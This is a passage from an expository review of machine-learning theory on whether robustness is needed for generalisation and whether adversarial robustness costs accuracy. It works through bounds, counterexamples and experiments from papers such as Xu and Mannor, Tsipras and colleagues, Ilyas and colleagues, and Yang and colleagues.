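In the next example, the learner returns a function that is not robust, whatever the training set. Inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the true label is always +1. The function outputs −1 on an interval of length 2^(−n) just to the right of each training point and +1 everywhere else, including at every training point.

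With n = 20, each interval is about a millionth of a unit long, so together they cover at most 0.00002 of the input space. The training error is 0, so the gap equals the test error, which is at most 0.00002 and goes to zero as n grows.

Yet ε is 1 for every partition into finitely many cells. In any cell, all but countably many points have other points of the cell arbitrarily close on their right, and a random draw misses any countable set with probability 1. Each training point therefore shares its cell with points inside its own −1 interval, and the loss is 0 at the training point but 1 at those points. Pseudo-robustness does not help, because the condition fails for all of the training points, not just a few.

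The learner also has almost no adversarial robustness. A test input withstands every change of up to 0.2 only if no −1 interval lies within that distance, which requires nearly all 20 training points to be further away. Averaged over training sets, the robust error at radius 0.2 is about 99.9%. As the training set grows, its points fill the space, so the robust error at any fixed radius tends to 100%, even though the ordinary error tends to 0.

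The learner is still weakly robust, as Xu and Mannor's equivalence theorem implies. Let $D_n$ contain every sample of size n that avoids the −1 intervals. For n = 20, a fresh sample is in $D_n$ with probability above 99.9%, and this probability tends to 1 as n grows. The average loss on any such sample is 0, which equals the training error.

Whether robustness is necessary for generalisation depends on the definition. Weak robustness is necessary, but it nearly restates generalisation. (K, ε)-robustness and adversarial robustness are not necessary. The learner is not uniformly stable either, because replacing one training point moves its interval and changes the loss there by 1. It generalises because its mistakes are rare. This learner is artificial, but image classifiers that are vulnerable to tiny perturbations have a similar pattern of errors. The images they misclassify lie close to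 many ordinary images but seldom occur themselves.

### Do overlapping classes make the bounds vacuous?

Than and colleagues argue that robustness bounds fail even for the best possible classifier when classes overlap, meaning that the same input can have either label. For example, healthy and ill patients can have the same blood-test result. The best possible classifier, the Bayes classifier, gives each input its more probable label and is still sometimes wrong. According to their theorem, under the 0-1 loss, this classifier has ε = 1 however one divides the overlap region into finitely many cells. They conclude that choosing better cells cannot help, and that the same problem affects every imperfect classifier.

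As worded, the theorem applies to no problem, because its overlap region is always empty. Than and colleagues define the margin of an example (x, y) as the largest distance around x within which some classifier outputs y everywhere, and the overlap region as the set of examples with margin zero. But a classifier that always outputs y does so at any distance from x, so every example has an unlimited margin and none falls in the overlap region.

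The overlap region is presumably meant to be the set of inputs at which both labels are possible. Even with this definition, the conclusion is false for some partitions. The Bayes classifier is a fixed function, so one can put all the examples it gets right in one cell and all those it gets wrong in another. (An example includes its label, so the same input can appear in both.) The loss is constant within each cell, so ε = 0 and K = 2. For 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the original bound limits the gap to 0.03, and this limit goes to zero with more data.

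Drawing those two cells requires knowing the classifier. The original bound works as intended for majority voting, even though it is an imperfect classifier, because its ε is 0 on cells fixed in advance, however much the classes overlap. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong at random, and that the rule uses 100 regions and 10,000 examples. Its training error is about 10%, and the bound limits its test error to about 27%. With a million examples the limit is about 12%, close to the true error of 10%.

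A narrower version of the complaint still holds, because ε is 1 whenever a cell contains both a correctly classified training example and a possible example that the classifier gets wrong. Where classes overlap, this happens with every partition of the inputs that ignores their labels. It will also happen with nearly every grid or clustering chosen without knowing where a neural network will make its mistakes. For the interval learner, it happens with every finite partition.

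Than and colleagues add that most deep learning algorithms involve randomness, for example in the order they process the training data. The original definition of robustness applies to the algorithm rather than to one trained model, so ε has to cover the worst model that any run could produce.

### Averaging over cells

Their repair starts from an exact identity. Let $p_i$ be the probability of cell i, $n_i$ the number of training examples in it, $a_i$ the model's average loss on fresh examples from the cell, and $L_i$ its average loss on the training examples there. Then

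$$\text{test error} = \text{training error} + \sum_i a_i\Big(p_i-\frac{n_i}{n}\Big) + \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,(a_i-L_i).$$

The usual sampling term bounds the first sum, and Xu and Mannor bound the second by ε, the largest difference in loss in any occupied cell. Than and colleagues propose three smaller quantities:

- The average worst difference takes the largest difference in each cell and averages over the cells, weighting each by its share of the training examples.
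- The average typical difference also averages within each cell, over the fresh examples that are likely to occur there.
- The local average loss keeps $a_i$ as it is. The training error then cancels, leaving $\sum_i (n_i/n)\,a_i$ plus the sampling term.

Suppose that 10,000 training examples fill 100 cells evenly and that the model gets them all right. It gets 2% of new examples wrong in each of five cells and none wrong elsewhere. Then ε is 1, the average worst difference is 0.05, and the average typical difference is 0.001. All three new bounds concern only the model that training produced, so they need no assumption about other runs or training sets.

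Than and colleagues tested the bounds on 20 publicly available networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They formed 10,000 cells around randomly chosen validation images, used the other validation images to estimate the unknown quantities, and set δ to 0.01. For comparison they used the original ε with the newer sampling term that counts only occupied cells. Three of the networks show the pattern:

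| Network | Error on validation images | Bound with original ε | Average worst difference | Average typical difference | Local average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 V1 | 30.2% | 152.7% | 152.7% | 91.7% | 62.5% |
| ResNet50 V1 | 23.9% | 143.1% | 143.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |
| SwinTransformer B V2 | 15.9% | 134.5% | 134.2% | 55.1% | 44.4% |

Averaging over cells achieved almost nothing on its own, because a typical cell held about 128 training images and nearly every cell contained at least one image that the network classified correctly and one that it misclassified. Smaller cells did not solve the problem. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, going from 100 cells to 10,000 reduced the training error plus the average worst difference from 1.00 to 0.28, but raised the sampling term from 0.02 to 2.3. The sum of the two was above 1 for every number of cells tested.

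The method works better when the loss is continuous. In principal component analysis on CIFAR-10 with 100 components, the loss is never positive, and its measured value was about −864. Without the sampling term, the estimate was about +2,127 using the original ε and −616 using the average worst difference.

The bounds that average within cells are below 100% for all 20 networks, largely because they use the validation images. The local average loss is the model's error on fresh examples, computed cell by cell and reweighted to match the training set. For ResNet18 V1 it is estimated at 31.0%, almost the same as the error on the validation images, and the sampling term adds another 31.5 points. Applying the coin-toss argument directly to the 50,000 validation images gives a much tighter bound. It puts the true error below 31% with 99% confidence, provided nobody used those images to choose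 the model. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio also use validation data to derive their guarantees for deep networks in general.

The estimates can also be too low. On CIFAR-10 with 100 cells, the local average loss for ResNet18 was about 1% and the sampling term about 2%, giving a supposed limit of about 3%, but the network misclassified 5.8% of the validation images. Than and colleagues acknowledge that the local average loss tends to underestimate the error and that their estimates may not reflect the true values well. The theorems still hold, but the computed figures are not guaranteed limits on the error.

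The average typical difference is more informative, because it still measures how much the loss varies among examples in the same part of the space. But it leaves out points that are very unlikely to occur, which are the points an attacker would look for. Than and colleagues suggest that a model can be vulnerable to attack in a few small areas and still generalise well. Their repair therefore fits the view that generalisation does not require worst-case robustness.

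### A proposed guarantee for unmodified networks

A bound that needs no validation images would be more useful. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) proposes one that an engineer can compute from the training set and apply to an unmodified network. Most earlier non-vacuous bounds for large networks applied to compressed or randomised versions of them. The new bound has no robustness term. It adds two quantities to the training error, one that depends mainly on how unevenly the training examples are spread over the cells and one that depends on how many cells they occupy.

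Than and Phan applied the bound to 30 ImageNet networks with up to 645 million parameters, using 200 cells and a stated confidence of 95%. They tried three partitions: cells around random centres in the space of images, cells around random centres in the internal representation of a trained ResNet-18, and clusters computed from the validation images. For ResNet50 V1, with a training error of 13.1% and a test error of 23.9%, the three bounds were 49.8%, 45.1% and 39.6%. For one vision transformer with 304 million parameters and a test error of 20.3%, the lowest bound was 30.0%.

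The bound behind these guarantees cannot be correct as stated. With random centres in image space, it equals the training error plus 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks, because the added terms don't depend on the network. A lookup table of the 1.28 million training images has a training error of 0, so the bound would limit its test error to about 37%. But the table guesses among 1,000 classes on new images, so its actual test error is about 99.9%.

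The mistake is in the step of the proof that compares fresh and training examples within a cell. Than and Phan hold the trained model fixed and treat the training examples in each cell as independent fresh draws. This is valid only if the model does not depend on those examples, but a trained model does. If it did not, the coin-toss argument would already limit the difference to about 0.1 percentage points.

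All 30 networks have test errors below their computed limits, but this is weak evidence for the theorem. The largest difference between training and test error is about 17 points, so any limit set further than that above the training error would have passed the same check. Than and Phan also report a correlation of 0.986, across six networks, between test error and a quantity from their theory that measures whether mistakes fall in densely populated cells. They compute that quantity from the network's errors on validation images in each cell, so we should expect a high correlation.

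### Ensemble robustness

Sensitivity can also be averaged over training runs. Zahavy, Kang and colleagues (2016), in *Ensemble Robustness and Generalization of Stochastic Deep Learning Algorithms*, start from the fact that a randomised algorithm returns a different network each time it runs. They call it ensemble robust if, for every training example $s_i$ and its cell $C_i$,

$$\mathbb{E}_A\Big[\max_{z\in C_i}|\ell(A_s,s_i)-\ell(A_s,z)|\Big]\le\bar\varepsilon,$$

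where the expectation is over the random choices in training. The condition still considers the worst point in the cell, and it must hold for every training example. Only the runs are averaged. If 3 runs in 100 produce a network that makes a mistake somewhere in the cell of a correctly classified example, the sensitivity there is 0.03, whereas the original ε would have to be 1.

Their main theorem limits the gap, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample and the run, to

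$$\sqrt{\frac{M\bar\varepsilon}{\delta}+\frac{2M^2}{\delta n}}.$$

With M = 1 and δ = 0.05, an average sensitivity of 0.03 gives a limit of at least 0.77. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would require a sensitivity below 0.0005, or fewer than one bad run in 2,000. The formula also omits the number of cells, which Zahavy and colleagues describe as hidden in $\bar\varepsilon$. The formula cannot be right without some restriction on the cells, because there are finitely many digital images of a given size, and each image and label could have its own cell. Every algorithm, including the lookup table, would then have $\bar\varepsilon$ = 0. A second theorem restores Xu and Mannor's sampling term and adds a penalty for variation between runs.

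Zahavy and colleagues say they want to explain how networks can generalise while being fragile to adversarial examples, not to give tight guarantees. They reply to Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio that deep learning is typically robust in the ensemble sense. To test this, they trained many small networks on MNIST and on notMNIST, a similar dataset of the letters A to J in different fonts. They used two randomised training methods, each with and without adversarial training, and varied the layer width and learning rate. For each configuration, they took five networks, searched for a damaging perturbation of each training image, recorded the largest change in loss, and averaged it over the five networks.

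Configurations with lower sensitivity had lower test error on MNIST for all four methods, and adversarial training improved robustness. On notMNIST the correlation was weaker for one method but still positive. This is some evidence that robustness and generalisation are correlated in practice, but it does not show that one causes the other, since a change in the learning rate or the training method could improve both. The search for perturbations was approximate, so it may have missed the worst ones.

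Ensemble robustness is not necessary for generalisation either. The interval learner makes no random choices, so averaging over runs still gives $\bar\varepsilon = 1$.

### Cells that depend on the training sample

Xu and Mannor left open whether a useful bound exists for cells that change with the training set, as in nearest-neighbour methods. The simplest such method copies the label of the closest training point, so it has one region per training point. Splitting each region by label gives 2n cells with ε = 0. With K = 2n, however, the sampling term is at least 1.67 for losses between 0 and 1, so the bound would be vacuous even if the proof covered such cells.

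This method can have a large gap, so no better analysis could prove that the gap is small in general. Suppose the correct label is always +1 and 10% of labels are flipped at random. The method reproduces every training label, so its training error is 0. A fresh example's label differs from its nearest neighbour's when exactly one of the two is flipped, which happens 18% of the time. The gap therefore stays at about 18 percentage points however much data there is.

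Even the lookup table counts as robust if an analyst can choose the cells after seeing the data, and limiting the number of cells does not prevent this. If one cell contains all the training points and another contains everything else, the table has ε = 0 with K = 2. For 10,000 examples, the original formula would then bound its generalisation gap by 0.03. Any valid bound must therefore also restrict how the cells can depend on the data.

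One restriction that works is to let only a few training examples determine the cells. Suppose an analyst picks m of the n training points as centres, assigns every input to its nearest centre, and splits the resulting regions by label. For any one choice of centres, the other n − m examples are independent of the cells, so the original proof applies to them. To cover every choice, the analyst divides δ by the number of possible choices. Letting the cells depend on the data in this way loosens the bound moderately. With 10,000 examples, 20 centres and two labels, the sampling term is about 0.19, compared with 0.08 for 40 cells fixed in advance. The centres themselves can shift the training error by at most another 0.002. This restriction does not help nearest-neighbour methods, because they use every training point as a centre and leave no independent examples.

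### Robustness and consistency

Xu and Mannor also leave open whether robustness is necessary for consistency (a test error that approaches the lowest possible value), at least for algorithms whose training error approaches the minimum. The interval learner shows that (K, ε)-robustness is not necessary, because its training error is 0 and its test error tends to 0, yet its ε is always 1.

Weak robustness is also not necessary for achieving the lowest possible test error when the labels are noisy. Suppose again that inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and that each label is +1 with probability 90%. The best possible classifier always answers +1 and has a test error of 10%. An algorithm could return this classifier with its answer at each training point changed to the label observed there. A new input almost surely differs from all the training points, so the test error is still 10%. The training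 error is 0, the minimum, so the algorithm meets Xu and Mannor's extra condition. The gap between training and test error stays at 10 percentage points for any amount of data, so the algorithm does not generalise, and by their equivalence theorem it is not weakly robust.

The same change turns any consistent classifier for this problem into one that is consistent but not weakly robust. The change alters the answer at individual points, which requires a very rich set of functions. If the algorithm chooses from a set with finite VC dimension, the training error of every function in the set approaches its test error. Every algorithm that uses the set is then weakly robust, whether or not it is consistent.

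## The view that robustness costs accuracy

The interval learner, which wrongly answers −1 just to the right of each training point, would be both more robust and more accurate if it answered +1 everywhere. Those who hold that robustness reduces accuracy argue that in many other classifiers, the patterns that make them fragile also make them accurate, so a training method that suppresses those patterns raises the test error. They usually report ordinary accuracy, which is 1 minus the test error, and robust accuracy, which is 1 minus the robust error.

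### Accuracy lost in adversarial training

Early evidence came from *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which compared 18 existing ImageNet networks and found that smaller perturbations were enough to fool the more accurate ones. On its fitted curve, the change per pixel needed to fool a network falls by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. But the networks also differed in design, so the comparison can't show that robustness itself lowers accuracy.

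In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) made a more direct comparison by training the same type of network with and without adversarial training. Their results on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, were as follows.

| Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary accuracy, ordinary training | Ordinary accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
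|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.2% | 89.6% | 1.0% | 69.9% |
| 4 | 92.2% | 86.5% | 0.1% | 57.8% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 79.6% | 0.0% | 41.9% |

On MNIST, the largest radius lowered ordinary accuracy by only two percentage points, and with few training examples adversarial training improved it. With the full training sets, adversarial training usually reduced ordinary accuracy. Later methods lose less accuracy, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. At the time, Zhang and colleagues took the trade-off as a design principle and built TRADES, a training method that balances accuracy against robustness.

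If accuracy falls after adversarial training, the training method may simply be poor. Tsipras and colleagues therefore constructed a problem on which no method can avoid the loss of accuracy.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

In their problem, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, and each is an independent normal variable with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. If p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when it deviates from its mean by more than three standard deviations toward the wrong label. A classifier that uses this average has an ordinary accuracy of 99.87%.

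If an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06, they can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature and move its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The weak features then have exactly the distribution of the opposite label, and their average gives the right answer 0.13% of the time. The attacker can't flip the strong feature, because its values are 1 and −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

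One might hope that a cleverer classifier could combine the two kinds of feature and keep most of both advantages. Tsipras and colleagues prove that none can. If a classifier has an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then against this attacker

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For the proof, let α be the classifier's error rate on unperturbed inputs whose strong feature is right, and β its error rate on those whose strong feature is misleading, both averaged over the two labels. Its ordinary error is then pα + (1 − p)β, which is at most δ.

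An attacked input with label +1 and a correct strong feature has a strong feature of +1 and weak features drawn from the distribution for −1, so it looks exactly like an unperturbed input with label −1 and a misleading strong feature. The classifier answers +1 on those unperturbed inputs only by mistake. Averaged over the two labels, it therefore gets attacked inputs with a correct strong feature right with probability β. By the same reasoning, it gets attacked inputs with a misleading strong feature right with probability α. Its accuracy under attack is pβ + (1 − p)α, which is at most p/(1 − p) times the ordinary error because p is at least one half.

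With p = 0.95 the factor is 19. The strong feature is misleading on 5% of unperturbed data, and a highly accurate classifier has to rely on the weak features in those cases. The attack creates the same kind of conflict in the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right, and there relying on the weak features gives the wrong answer. A classifier with 99.87% ordinary accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most about 2.6%. The limit is 19% at 99% ordinary accuracy and 76% at 96%. At 95% the limit is also 95%, which a classifier can achieve by using only the strong feature.

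### Why more data does not help

The theorem holds for every function from inputs to labels, regardless of the training data, and even if the function was chosen by somebody who knows the distribution exactly. In the example, the best possible classifier combines the strong feature with the weak ones and reaches an ordinary accuracy of about 99.95%. The theorem implies that its robust accuracy is at most about 1%. More data would bring an ordinary learner closer to this classifier and so make the learner less robust.

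Tsipras and colleagues also prove this for a linear support vector machine trained on unlimited data. If η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, ordinary training gives more than 99% ordinary accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training makes the machine ignore the weak features, and both accuracies are then p. So even with unlimited data, an engineer who wants robustness has to change the training objective and accept lower accuracy.

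In this example, the only information that survives the attack is the strong feature, which is wrong 5% of the time. The example therefore differs from problems where a robust and accurate classifier exists but takes more training data to find. If p were 1, the strong feature would be enough and there would be no trade-off.

### Does the attack change the correct answer?

The main objection is that the attack is too strong to test robustness, because it changes which label is correct. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) counts a perturbed input as an adversarial example only if its original label is still the most probable one under the data distribution. The perturbations in the construction don't meet this definition. In the example, after an attack on an input with label +1, the weak features typically favour −1 by about 66 million to one, while the strong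 feature favours +1 by at most 19 to one. Together they favour −1 by more than three million to one under the distribution of unattacked data. The paper acknowledges that its objection depends on this definition.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, likewise call the trade-off an illusion. They judge a perturbation by a reference classifier, such as human vision, and count it as adversarial only if the reference gives the same answer before and after. They prove that the trade-off vanishes when the reference is the best possible classifier. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the best classifier can't disagree with itself and so has no adversarial error by definition. They add that the trade-off returns if the reference is not the best possible classifier, which is the case for human vision if people are less accurate than the best machine.

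Their analysis of the usual definition is more informative. Suppose that some classifier with the lowest possible ordinary error also gives the same answer throughout the perturbation radius around almost every input. Its robust error then equals its ordinary error, which is the lowest value possible, so minimising robust error does not reduce accuracy. With unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, robustness can therefore reduce accuracy only if the most probable label changes within the radius of some inputs. The objectors are right about the mathematics, and the remaining question is whether a classifier should be penalised for changing its answer where the most probable label changes.

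Tsipras and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that the construction is still relevant. First, the attack is small compared with the features. In the example it changes each feature by 0.06, while the strong feature is 1 or −1 and each weak feature has a standard deviation of 1. Second, they question the common assumption that human performance shows that perfect accuracy and robustness are compatible. On some benchmarks people are less accurate than machines, perhaps because the machines use fragile patterns that people ignore. Third, even where a perfect and robust classifier exists, actual networks may get their accuracy from fragile patterns, and will lose some of it if robust training stops them from using those patterns.

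Whether the objection succeeds depends on what makes a label correct. If somebody slightly alters a medical scan to hide a tumour, the patient still has the tumour, even if the altered file is statistically indistinguishable from the scans of healthy people. The odds of three million to one apply only to unaltered inputs. Here the usual definition is right and the trade-off is real. But if somebody redraws a handwritten 3 as a 5, the correct answer has changed, and a classifier that still answers 3 is wrong.

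The second case also occurs in practice. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found that making digit classifiers more robust in the usual sense made them more likely to miss changes that turn one digit into another. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) reports that the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8 is too large for some images, which lowers accuracy, and needlessly small for others. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) makes the same criticism of a single fixed radius on theoretical grounds and adapts the region around each point to the data.

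Later measurements suggest that the classes in common image datasets are well separated at the usual perturbation radii. If so, the construction does not explain most of the drop in accuracy that adversarial training causes on them. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) instead attributes the drop seen in practice to too few training examples. The remaining reply from Tsipras and colleagues is that networks rely on fragile patterns whether or not they have to, which can be tested on real images.

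### Useful but fragile features in real images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues carried out the best-known test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They define a feature as a function f that maps each input to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes each y·f(x) as small as possible. In the example above, the strong feature's average is 0.90 and falls to 0.84 under attack, so it is robustly useful. Each weak feature's average falls from 0.03 to −0.03, so it is useful but not robustly useful.

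To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only fragile features could help. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a target class and searched for a small perturbation that made an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 assign the image to that class. They then labelled the perturbed image with the target class. The length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of squared changes) was at most 0.5 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over an image, a perturbation of that length changes each pixel value by about 2 on the 0–255 scale. To a person, the perturbed images look like normal photographs with the wrong labels.

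They made two versions of the training set. In one, they chose the target class at random, so an image's visible content had almost no relation to its label. In the other, they moved every class to the next one in the list, so all the cats were labelled "deer". They trained new networks on each version and tested them on unmodified images with the correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (nine groups of animals) |
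|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, each class moved to the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The second version is the more convincing test. A network that relied on what people see in the images would have learned to call cats deer, and would get nearly every test image wrong. An accuracy of 43.7% means that the perturbations contained patterns typical of real deer, which the network used to recognise unmodified deer. In the random version, some visible cues may have leaked in with the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Goh which found that such leakage could account for a small amount of accuracy. Leakage can't explain the second version's result, because the visible cues there favour the wrong class.

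A companion experiment tested whether removing fragile features from the data makes ordinary training produce a robust network. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network's internal representations of the two nearly matched. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label. The new images therefore contained mainly the features that the robust network used. As a control, they did the same with an ordinary network. The results on unmodified CIFAR-10 test images were as follows.

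| Training images | Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, radius 0.25 | Robust accuracy, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network | ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network in the last row generalises without being robust. It labels new images about as well as the network trained on images rebuilt from the robust network, but it has almost no resistance to attack. The relabelled images show that the fragile patterns in real photographs, unlike the interval learner's mistakes, help with prediction on new data. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples arise only because networks overfit their training sets.

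The experiments do not show that a network needs fragile features to be accurate, since robust features might carry the same information. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple problem where ordinary training finds a fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one exists. They conclude that fragility is partly a human notion, since people choose which changes count as small, and training only for accuracy does not favour the features that people use.

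*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that networks trained on fragile features generalise, but argues that some adversarial examples do not use such features. It calls these examples "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of network weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this possibility in 2019, citing adversarial examples by Nakkiran from which a new network could not learn to classify normal images.

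### Transformers with unlimited tasks and examples

In October 2026, Kumano proved in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that the trade-off also arises with in-context learning, in which a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns a new task from examples in its input without any change to its parameters. Kumano studied linear transformers, a simplified kind common in theoretical work, and trained them adversarially on many classification tasks so that they would be robust on tasks they had not seen.

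In each task the label y is again +1 or −1. An input is a rotation of y times a normally distributed vector with mean μ and covariance Σ. All tasks share μ and Σ, but each has its own rotation. The transformer receives labelled, unperturbed examples and one query, which an attacker has moved by less than the length of μ. The attacker therefore can't move a query at the centre of one class even halfway to the centre of the other.

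The result depends on k, the number of different noise levels among the directions that help separate the classes. Suppose the transformer has at least k layers and training finds the minimum of the adversarial loss with unlimited tasks and unlimited examples per task. If k is at least 2 and the perturbation radius is above zero, the transformer's ordinary error exceeds the lowest possible error by the same positive constant on every task. If k is 1, the excess is zero.

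The reason lies in how the best classifiers weigh their features. If feature i has mean $\mu_i y$ and variance $\lambda_i$, and the features are independent, the two sets of weights are

$$w_i^{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i},\qquad w_i^{\text{robust}}=\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau},$$

where τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the radius. The ordinary classifier gives a large weight to a feature with a small mean if it also has very little noise. An attacker can exploit that weight, so the robust classifier reduces it. When all the variances are equal, τ shrinks every weight by the same factor and the predictions stay the same, which is why k = 1 costs nothing.

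For example, take two features with means 2y and 0.3y and standard deviations 1 and 0.1. The best ordinary classifier has weights of 2 and 30. Its accuracy is 99.98%, but its robust accuracy at radius 0.5 is 29%. The best robust classifier has weights of about 1.6 and 1.1. Its robust accuracy is 94.5%, and its ordinary accuracy is 98.6%.

The theorem implies that robustness reduces accuracy, but not by how much. At radius 0.1 in the same example, the best robust classifier's ordinary error is about 0.020%, compared with 0.016% for the best ordinary classifier. The earlier objection also still applies, because at radius 0.5 the attacker can move the second feature from 0.3 to −0.2, which makes the other label more probable for a typical input. At radius 0.1 this happens only to the few inputs near the boundary, and the loss of accuracy is negligible.

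The theorem is also limited to tasks whose inputs are normally distributed with a common mean and covariance, so even the unseen tasks closely resemble the training tasks. It assumes that training reaches the true minimum. Kumano tested six-layer transformers with standard attention on real images, using classes that were absent from training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%. This last drop is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, so it is weak evidence that adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy.

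### How large the cost can be

Another theorem from October 2026 limits the loss of accuracy when the radius is small. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the decision boundaries of the best robust and the best ordinary classifier, where a classifier can be any function. Within any bounded region, the distance between the two boundaries is at most a constant times the radius if the ordinary boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times the square root of the radius if it has corners. The theorem doesn't limit the error rate directly, but it implies that, for a fixed problem that meets its conditions, the lost accuracy shrinks to zero as the radius does.

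The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues, contrasting it with their own result, describe it as covering only linear ones. The two results are consistent because Morris and colleagues assume that the inputs have a continuous density, while the strong feature in Tsipras and colleagues' construction takes only two values. The constant in Morris and colleagues' result can also grow with the number of features, and in the smooth case it grows in proportion to that number. The radius in the construction is 6/√d, which shrinks more slowly than such a constant grows. With enough weak features, an attacker who makes only a tiny change to each can still defeat any highly accurate classifier.

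## The view that robustness and accuracy are compatible

Those who think accuracy and robustness are compatible blame the loss of accuracy on the training method, not on the problem itself. They argue that a classifier with both properties exists for the common image datasets, and they try to find out why training doesn't produce one.

### How far apart the classes are

Two images with different labels conflict if they lie less than two perturbation radii apart, because an attacker could turn both into the same image, and no classifier can give that image both labels. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real datasets contain such pairs. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image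 with a different label. The smallest distances were as follows.

| Dataset | Usual perturbation radius | Twice the radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

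All of these distances are more than twice the radius. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of differently labelled images differs by 54 at some pixel value on the 0–255 scale, while the attacker may change each value by at most 8. SVHN has the smallest margin, and its figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images: two copies of one image with different labels, and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet also contains three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

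These measurements come from samples, so a larger sample might contain closer pairs. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within two radii of a differently labelled training image, which gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.03% of new images would lie that close to one. This bound does not cover how close new images might come to uncollected images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and argue that close pairs are too rare to affect accuracy on the test sets.

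### A classifier that is accurate and smooth

Yang and colleagues then prove that separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Suppose that any two possible inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart. For each class i, let dist(x, Xᵢ) be the distance from x to the nearest possible input of that class, and define the score

$$f_i(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,X_i)}{r}.$$

The classifier predicts the class with the lowest score. For an input x of class y, the score of y is 0 and every other score is at least 2. By the triangle inequality, moving x by some amount changes its distance to any class by at most that amount, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. If x moves by less than r, the score of y stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, so the prediction remains correct. The ordinary error is therefore 0, and so is the robust error at every radius below r.

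If all possible CIFAR-10 images were as far apart as the training images, r would be 0.106. An attack of size 0.031 could then raise the correct class's score no higher than 0.29 and lower the other classes' scores no further than 1.71.

The theorem is consistent with the examples in which robustness reduces accuracy, because the classes in those examples are not separated. The stripes in Zhang and colleagues' toy problem touch, and the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' construction follow normal distributions, which overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that such examples do not describe image classification at the usual perturbation radii. Their measurements are good evidence that, for these datasets and this kind of perturbation, overlapping classes do not cause most of the loss in accuracy.

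### Realistic and unrealistic perturbations

Stutz, Hein and Schiele examined whether the apparent trade-off between robustness and accuracy depends on the kind of perturbation that attackers use. Rotating a letter slightly produces another realistic image, but adding faint noise to a background that is always black in real data does not. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* reports separate experiments on these two kinds of perturbation.

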